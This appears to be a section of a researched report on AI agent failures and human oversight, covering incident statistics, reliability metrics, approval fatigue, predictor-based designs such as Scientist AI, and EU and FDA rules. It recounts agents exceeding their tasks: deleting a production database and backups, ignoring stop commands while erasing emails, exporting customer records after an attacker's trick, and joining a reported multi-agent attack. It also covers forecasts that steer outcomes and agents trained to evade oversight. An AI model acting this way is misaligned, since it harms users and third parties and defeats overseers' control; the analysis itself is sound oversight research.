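The team classified an incident as low-autonomy if the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. There were 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. They then identified twelve failure modes and labelled each incident with all that applied. The percentages in the table are shares of the incidents at each autonomy level.

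| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| User can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| User can't see what the system is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| User can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| System goes beyond what the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
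| Nobody notices an error before it has an effect | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Error is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Old permissions carry over to new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
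| User becomes dependent on the system | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All twelve modes occur at both levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy mostly changes the form of a failure, including how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, a student asked an image generator to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems went beyond the request. The student could discard the picture, but the journalist had already paid.

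People may also have too little time to intervene. An agent working for a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox. Her repeated commands to stop didn't work, so she had to get to her computer to shut it down, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

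Some victims had never used the agent. One agent removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do with the booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

These counts can't give failure rates, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without incident. If there had been a billion chatbot conversations and ten million agent tasks over the same period, the 453 chatbot incidents and 242 agent incidents would imply that agents failed about 50 times as often per use. If the numbers of conversations and tasks had been equal, chatbots would have the higher rate. The databases also depend on what journalists find and consider worth reporting, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent.

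The largest contrast in the table comes partly from the definitions. A user involved in every contribution will usually have a chance to react, so few low-autonomy failures could count as too late to stop.

Wang and colleagues also argue that lowering autonomy changes how a system fails, not whether it fails. Their data can't establish this because it covers only failures, which leaves out the cases where lower autonomy prevented harm. Experiments that give one model the same request with and without tools are better evidence of the deployment mode's effect.

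The study ended too early to include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

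### How errors add up over a long task

An agent may delete a database with one wrong step, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to complete 90% of such tasks.

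Agents can do much better than this if they correct their own mistakes. A coding agent might run a test, see it fail and fix the code. If an agent with a 1% error rate notices and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

But an agent can repair a mistake only if the effects can be undone. Suppose five of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a file with no backup. At 99% accuracy per step, about 5% of tasks will include an irreversible mistake, however good the agent is at fixing the others.

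Errors may also be correlated, because an agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to make many mistakes. For example, an agent might make no errors in 90% of its tasks and get a tenth of the steps wrong in the rest. Its average accuracy per step would still be 99%, but it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Its failures would be much worse, averaging ten mistakes each.

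Correlation also makes self-correction less dependable, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may check its work against the same misunderstanding, as may a second copy of the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorised users and admitted everyone else. No check in the publishing process caught the error, and more than 170 applications were published with it.

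### Reliability and average accuracy

Average accuracy doesn't reveal whether an agent's failures are predictable or how much damage they do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure four other properties, which they take from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
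- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

For example, two agents might both have an average accuracy of 60%. The first always succeeds at the same six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four. The second has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but it can't do this with the second.

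To measure consistency of results, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the scores across tasks. The first agent scores 1, because p is always either 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline. The newer models were much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Even the newest models' results varied from one attempt to the next. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers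 reworded the instructions.

The newest models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues rightly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on the general tasks they were no better than older models at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent with this weakness will ask people for help at the wrong times if it relies on its own confidence.

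The study covers only two sets of tasks, a language model judged the safety violations, and different software around the models might have produced different results. Still, it gives a clear reason not to remove human review just because average accuracy has risen. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant, because the user can catch the other 10%, but unacceptable working alone.

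### What approval prompts reveal about attention

Companies commonly try to catch those errors with approval prompts. Before the agent runs a command or edits a file, the software shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. New users turned off prompts entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

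The high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. If only one request in 200 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.5% of requests. A user who approves everything without reading will make the same decisions, except that they will also approve the harmful request.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users are moving from approving each action (in the loop) to stepping in when something looks wrong (on the loop). We can't tell whether they catch more mistakes this way, because a user may interrupt just to add a detail. The figures also come from the company that makes the product, and people who keep using an agent probably differ from those who give up on it.

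What the prompt displays also matters. A developer may understand a command that deletes one file but not know what a long script will do, or what else an access token allows. The PocketOS agent used a token issued for managing internet domains that also allowed it to delete production data. A prompt that showed only the command would not have shown how the token got that authority.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

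*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, and it keeps asking for permission. After enough harmless requests, users stop examining them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

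Mitchell and colleagues also expect a slower decline, in which people who delegate their work lose skill, like Bainbridge's plant operators, and get worse at recognising the agent's mistakes. Beginners may be at particular risk because they might never learn the skill. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

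If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and a developer trains a model on those approvals, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make problems harder to notice, so users approve even more. A similar use of user approval led to OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but an agent trained this way could also take harmful actions that its user had nominally authorised.

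Each step in this argument is plausible, but there is still little evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts, studies of other kinds of automation, and an experiment on brain activity during essay writing. None of these measures whether the same person catches fewer of an agent's mistakes after months of approving its actions.

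Penda Health's clinical officers didn't appear to lose skill, perhaps because they made each decision before the model commented on it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people using agents record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotating people between tasks, and grouping related changes so users can review them together.

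Another of their proposals would help test the argument. A company could plant known errors in an agent's output and measure how many its reviewers catch. This would distinguish attentive reviewers from those who approve everything, which approval rates can't do. But the company could also use the data to monitor employees for other purposes, and reviewers might learn to look only for the kind of error that is planted.

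Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often partway through a long plan. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt they would be enough for users too tired to read them. They also acknowledge that users may dislike features that make them think harder, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave those features out.

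### Saving review for irreversible actions

A company can also reduce how many decisions people have to make. It can start an agent with narrow permissions, widen them as the agent performs well, keep backups, and require human review only for irreversible actions. Rabanser and colleagues support part of this approach, suggesting that companies set minimum standards for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial to live systems, and stricter standards for agents that work with less supervision.

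Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to specify what an agent may do without approval, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. The remaining disagreement is over how much a good record should count, and whether a person who is rarely needed will still be able to judge difficult cases.

Suppose a user has to approve all 100 steps of the earlier task, five of which are irreversible, and becomes so tired that they catch only 20% of the errors. About 3.9% of tasks will still include an irreversible mistake. If the user reviews only the five irreversible steps and catches 80% of the errors in them, about 1% of tasks will. The catch rates are invented, but they show how asking for fewer approvals could make an agent safer.

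Permissions and backups help even when the reviewer misses something. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two ways of controlling a computer can look equally capable but differ in how much damage a mistake does and how easily someone can reverse it. A single shell command, for instance, can replace many clicks and leave a clearer log, but often has more direct power over files and networks.

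Protections such as backups are much more useful if the agent cannot delete or bypass them. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could delete them with the same token that gave it access to the database. In another case, a Google agent clearing one project's cache erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Companies may also fail to recognise which actions are irreversible. Exporting data may not look destructive because the original stays intact, but the export cannot be undone once an outsider has a copy. In one case, an attacker tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. No person had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

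It also takes a long time to show that an agent rarely makes destructive errors. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 comparable tasks without such an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Changing the agent's model or permissions makes much of that evidence less relevant.

Each uneventful task gives the overseer more reason to relax. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. A company that gives an agent more freedom because of its good record should expect staff to watch the agent less closely, and shouldn't count on them to notice the first serious mistake.

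## The proposal to build predictors instead of agents

Backups, permission checks and approval prompts limit the damage an agent can do. Under an older proposal, developers would build no agents, only systems that answer questions or estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the results. Many of its supporters worry that if a future system far more capable than people pursues the wrong goal, nobody may be able to correct it.

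### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such software, because it has no goal it could advance by misleading the driver.

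Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by the last step of a program, in a passage that Gwern Branwen (2016) quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in most or all modern software, and he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

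Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, considered an "oracle", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Unlike Karnofsky, they thought it might have its own goals, so they examined ways to confine it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because its answers could influence the people who read them.

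In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. To build a bridge, one service might propose designs, another test their strength and a third estimate the cost, while engineers choose among the results. Some services could still act, but only within a narrow task.

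### How Scientist AI would work

The most developed version of the idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the *International AI Safety Report*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI with two components. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

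Suppose patients who take a certain drug recover faster. The drug may work, or healthier patients may be more likely to take it. The world model might give the first theory a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If a new patient on the drug has an 80% chance of recovery under the first theory and a 50% chance under the second, the inference machine weights each prediction by its theory's probability instead of treating one theory as certain. The result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%.

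Bengio and his co-authors argue that an agent must have intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world to be dangerous. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to affect the world. They want scientists to use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. They also want it to act as a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones.

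In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system (Time, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). It started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). By January 2026, he was saying he was very confident that developers could build AI without hidden goals (interview reported in Infobae, *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución*).

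In July, his team published a detailed safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They propose to label the training data so that the system can distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would then be evidence about its author, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The labels are meant to let the system learn from human writing without imitating the writers' errors, flattery or goals.

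The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, we group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones and take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, at most one training run in a billion would produce a dangerous predictor.

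The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is hard. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

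But the errors may well have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates the harm of gradual influence could approve all of those messages. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper presents the number only as an illustration. But the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. The theorem also measures danger by the estimates of an ideal predictor with the same data and starting assumptions. If the data would mislead even that predictor, the bound offers no protection.

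The proposal in the July paper is far from a finished system. The paper specifies what the labelling of the training data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and several of its assumptions still need testing. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the work is a foundation, and the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

### Answers too complicated to check

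Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that showing people a plan doesn't help much if they can't understand it. His example is a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein it predicts will cure cancer. People who ask why can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted, so they must either accept the recommendation on faith or give up a possible cure. Bainbridge's plant operators also had to oversee a system whose decisions they couldn't verify.

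Requiring plans that people can understand may not solve the problem, because the programmer then has to define a good explanation, and the system will search for explanations that score well by that definition. If the score depends on whether the outcome is good, a false explanation may score best because it leads the user to act in the desired way. If the score depends on whether the user's beliefs prove accurate, the system may favour outcomes that are easy to predict over ones that are good for the user.

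*Tools versus agents* also argues that because any summary of a complex plan leaves things out, the rules for writing summaries become as important as an agent's goals. People can't choose the best rules by comparing sample summaries unless they already understand the plans behind them. Checking a few plans in detail provides only weak protection when a single bad plan could be disastrous.

These objections apply most strongly when an answer is as hard to check as it was to find, but many answers are easier to check. Yudkowsky points out that mathematicians and programmers needed decades to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check a particular solution by turning the cube. A laboratory can likewise make the cancer protein and test it on cells without understanding how the system found it. But tests in patients take years, and some plans, such as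 an economic reform, can't be tried safely on a small scale. The human has a real choice only if a practical test would expose a bad answer before it does serious harm.

### Why companies prefer agents

Branwen argues that tool AI would lose to agents even if it were safer. People slow down any process that has to wait for them. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Customers also usually want the job done for them. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination and would often rather not drive.

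People may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person contributed a great deal at first. Branwen writes that as the programs improved, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

His second argument is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment to settle a question, or spend longer on a hard problem. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

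The economic argument has held up well. According to Infobae, Bengio himself acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he has also urged companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. He evidently doesn't expect a safer design to win on its own. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the commercial pressure to persist.

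The argument about learning is less convincing as a case against predictors. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A predictor can make these choices without being able to send an email or spend money. Experiments require action, but a scientist can carry them out after a predictor has estimated which would be most informative. This will usually be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory. The delay may be acceptable in drug research, where trials take years anyway, but much less so in software development.

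### A forecast that makes itself true

A system can change the world through its predictions alone. Google Maps, for example, affects the traffic it predicts. Branwen points out that many drivers follow its directions, so a side street may become congested because the software recommended it.

Suppose a system publishes a forecast, p, of the probability that a struggling bank will fail this year. If p is below 0.60, customers stay calm and the true probability of failure is 0.30. If p is 0.60 or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the true probability rises to 0.95. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the true probability after it is published. Here, 0.30 and 0.95 are both self-consistent.

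Developers often score probabilistic forecasts by log loss, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better. The expected loss of a published forecast is

L(p) = −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

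The alarming forecast of 0.95 gets by far the best score, because it causes a bank run and makes the outcome easier to predict. Even a forecast of 0.60, which publication makes badly wrong, scores better than an accurate 0.30. Switching to squared error, another common measure, wouldn't help, because the expected error falls from 0.21 at 0.30 to about 0.05 at 0.95.

A system can also cause a bank run even if its score does not reward doing so. For example, a developer might retrain it each year to match the previous year's failure rate among similar banks. If its first forecast is 0.25, the developer observes a rate of 0.30 and later forecasts settle there, but if its first forecast is 0.70, the observed rate is 0.95 and they settle at that level instead. Every update makes the forecast more accurate, so nobody looking only at accuracy would see a problem.

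### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the reward for influencing events. The developer withholds a small, random share of the forecasts and scores only those. When a forecast is withheld, the bank's customers stay calm and the bank has a 0.30 probability of failing, so the best forecast is 0.30. Publishing a forecast of 0.95 wouldn't raise the system's score, because published forecasts don't count towards it.

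A developer who withholds 1% of 10,000 forecasts has only 100 to learn from, and the people affected by those 100 cases go without a forecast that might have helped them. In a hospital, withholding a forecast keeps treatment from distorting a sepsis monitor's data, but it could also mean that nobody treats a patient in time.

The system also learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. That is often what people need from a warning. If a bank has a 90% chance of failing without help, a regulator should know this, even if the warning leads to a rescue that cuts the risk to 10%. This kind of forecast is much less useful to a driver, because a road that would be clear if nobody got a recommendation may be jammed once the software recommends it to everyone.

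Bengio and his co-authors' first proposal used a similar idea without withholding any forecasts. Scientist AI would predict events in an imagined world in which it didn't exist or had no influence. The 2026 design instead estimates how publishing a forecast would change the outcome and looks for self-consistent forecasts. If there is more than one, separate software chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can inspect. For the bank, the software could choose 0.30 because that forecast leads to less harm.

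That would be the right choice, but it would also decide what happens to the bank. The design leaves this decision to software that people can inspect, rather than to the predictor, but somebody still has to define harm. Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. If people always prevent a disaster when the forecast probability is high and never when it is low, any published number will be wrong. The software then has to find the forecast closest to the probability that results from publishing it, or publish nothing.

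### When training rewards control

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a way to identify these incentives with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows a system's decision, the events that follow and the score the system is supposed to maximise, with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control an event only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the event, to its score.

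For the published bank forecast, the path is:

forecast → withdrawals → bank failure → score

If nobody reads the forecast, it can't affect whether the bank fails. The system's score still depends on predicting the outcome correctly, but the system can't raise its score by causing the failure.

A complete path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if the self-consistent forecasts were 0.30 and 0.70, both would have an expected loss of 0.61, so the score would create no incentive to choose one over the other.

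The diagram has to include everything that affects which system the developer ends up with. Training on records of past bank failures creates no path, because today's forecasts can't change the past. But suppose a company trains 20 versions on those records, publishes each version's forecasts in a different region for a year and keeps the most accurate version. This favours any version whose forecasts cause bank runs, although no version received a reward for causing one. Bengio and his co-authors therefore rule out selecting versions based on what happens after deployment, and allow new observations only as data for a later training run.

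The proposal also includes a stricter mathematical test called consequence invariance. The system's starting assumptions treat some future outcomes as interchangeable, such as heads and tails in a coin toss. If the labels of these outcomes are swapped, training should work in exactly the same way. An objective that rewards a predictor for bringing about heads would fail the test.

The test can miss some kinds of control. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. Swapping up and down shows that an invariant predictor can't steer the number towards 5, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which stays the same after the swap. According to the paper, the property is also difficult to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

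Both methods analyse what training rewards, but a system may learn something its developers never rewarded. Bengio and his co-authors worry that a model can pick up human goals, such as self-preservation, just by learning to imitate human writing, so they also want to label the training data. For the same reason, the absence of a path in a diagram doesn't prove that a system has no goals.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

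Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent from it by writing a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and feeds back the result. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this and calls for security measures and laws to prevent misuse. Karnofsky's distinction has the same weakness, since a programmer can reconnect the calculation and the action after separating them.

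Using Scientist AI as a guardrail deliberately pairs it with an agent. Bengio told the Guardian, as quoted by TRT World, that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A developer would therefore need a predictor as capable as its best agent, and anyone who stole or misused that predictor could turn it into another agent of similar ability.

A guardrail also needs a threshold. In the 2026 design, it compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without a proposed output, and withholds the output if the difference is too large. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an agent takes 50 actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.09. The guardrail allows all of them, but if the increases add up, a 0.1% risk becomes about 8%. The paper suggests addressing this with a total risk budget, but leaves the details to future work. It also assumes that withholding an output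 is the safe choice, which isn't true when the output is a warning to a pilot or a doctor.

A guardrail that blocks actions automatically would at least avoid approval fatigue, though people might switch it off if it blocked too much legitimate work.

Building predictors instead of agents can therefore avoid training that rewards a system for steering events, which is one important source of danger. It also lets people test an answer before acting on it. The predictor can still be mistaken, and both benefits can disappear once someone connects it to software that acts on its answers. LawZero says that its safety argument doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor, and that it is now researching how to build such systems.

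## How law sets oversight duties for advice, monitoring and autonomous action

The EU, the United States and the UK leave developers free to build agents instead of predictors. Their laws base duties mainly on how a system is used, but they give the human different roles. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make human oversight possible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software more strictly if a clinician can't check its advice. Britain's law on self-driving cars moves most of the responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to a company.

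### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the first group as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second group is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

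The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer's overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
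- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who knows that the first has confirmed a match may simply agree.

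The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer decides how many cases each employee reviews and how quickly. Awareness may not help much, since the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false alert had been sure that they would never do so.

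### Which systems the duties cover, and when

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The table applies the amended Act to systems like those in the earlier cases.

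| System | Main duties under the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI; mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Coding agent | Usually the same as a chatbot, but source code needs no mark | 2 August 2026 |
| Agent that ranks job applicants | High-risk duties, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis monitor that needs outside approval as a medical device | High-risk duties, unless the Commission finds that existing law protects patients equally well | 2 August 2028 |
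| Self-driving car or aircraft system | Few direct duties; vehicle and aviation law applies instead | Set by those laws |

The law mainly requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must learn they are dealing with an AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Agents that talk to people have the same duty. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will contact a person, it should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI every time, according to a summary of the draft guidelines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*.

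Disclosure protects people from mistaking a machine for a human, but it wouldn't have helped the participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, who knew they were using a chatbot.

A coding agent that can delete a company's production database usually falls outside Article 14, because the Act classifies systems by their field of use, not by the damage they could do there. Article 14 would apply if the agent served as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply. But the Omnibus narrowed that category, and its recitals exclude software intended only for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance.

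Classification also depends heavily on the system's "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. A provider can therefore keep a general agent out of the high-risk category by not offering it for high-risk work, but it can't advertise the agent to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the small print. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, so the Act doesn't require someone who uses an agent on a private inbox to supervise it, though they are still responsible for doing so in the ordinary sense.

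### Applying Article 14 to an agent

The AI Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act covers them anyway, because its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The paper finds that the duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

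One example is a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks candidates, arranges interviews and sends rejections. This is a high-risk use, so a recruiter must be able to override the agent and stop it.

If the agent sends 200 rejections a minute and the recruiter needs 30 seconds to notice that it has misread a qualification, it will already have rejected 100 people. The recruiter can stop the rest and write to those 100, but some may already have accepted other jobs. A stop button also has to leave the system in a safe state, and it is not obvious which state is safe when half the applicants have received an answer. A stop button would have been almost useless with the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds.

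Article 14 requires "effective" oversight that suits the system's autonomy. It doesn't mention irreversible actions, but nobody can effectively oversee one after it has happened. The most natural reading is that the agent has to stop for approval before such an action, or lack the permissions to take it. Approval alone may not be enough, because recruiters could develop approval fatigue. A provider would therefore need some evidence that recruiters read what they approve.

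Like Li and Zhao, Nannini and colleagues favour enforcing permissions outside the language model. They also warn that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight if training rewards it for finishing tasks and every request for approval makes it less likely to finish.

Nannini and colleagues' strictest conclusion is that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably after release. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or intended purpose. For example, the recruitment agent might remember which candidates managers liked and gradually begin to favour graduates of two universities. This change may be acceptable if the provider foresaw and assessed this kind of adaptation, but a provider that can't trace what changed or when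 can't show that the agent still complies.

When Nannini and colleagues published their analysis in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically about agents, and most of the technical standards were still confidential drafts. The postponement gives regulators time to publish both, but it also means that Article 14 will not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027. Data protection law already restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

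### The FDA's test for medical advice

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, sets out four criteria that software must meet to escape regulation as a device:

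1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

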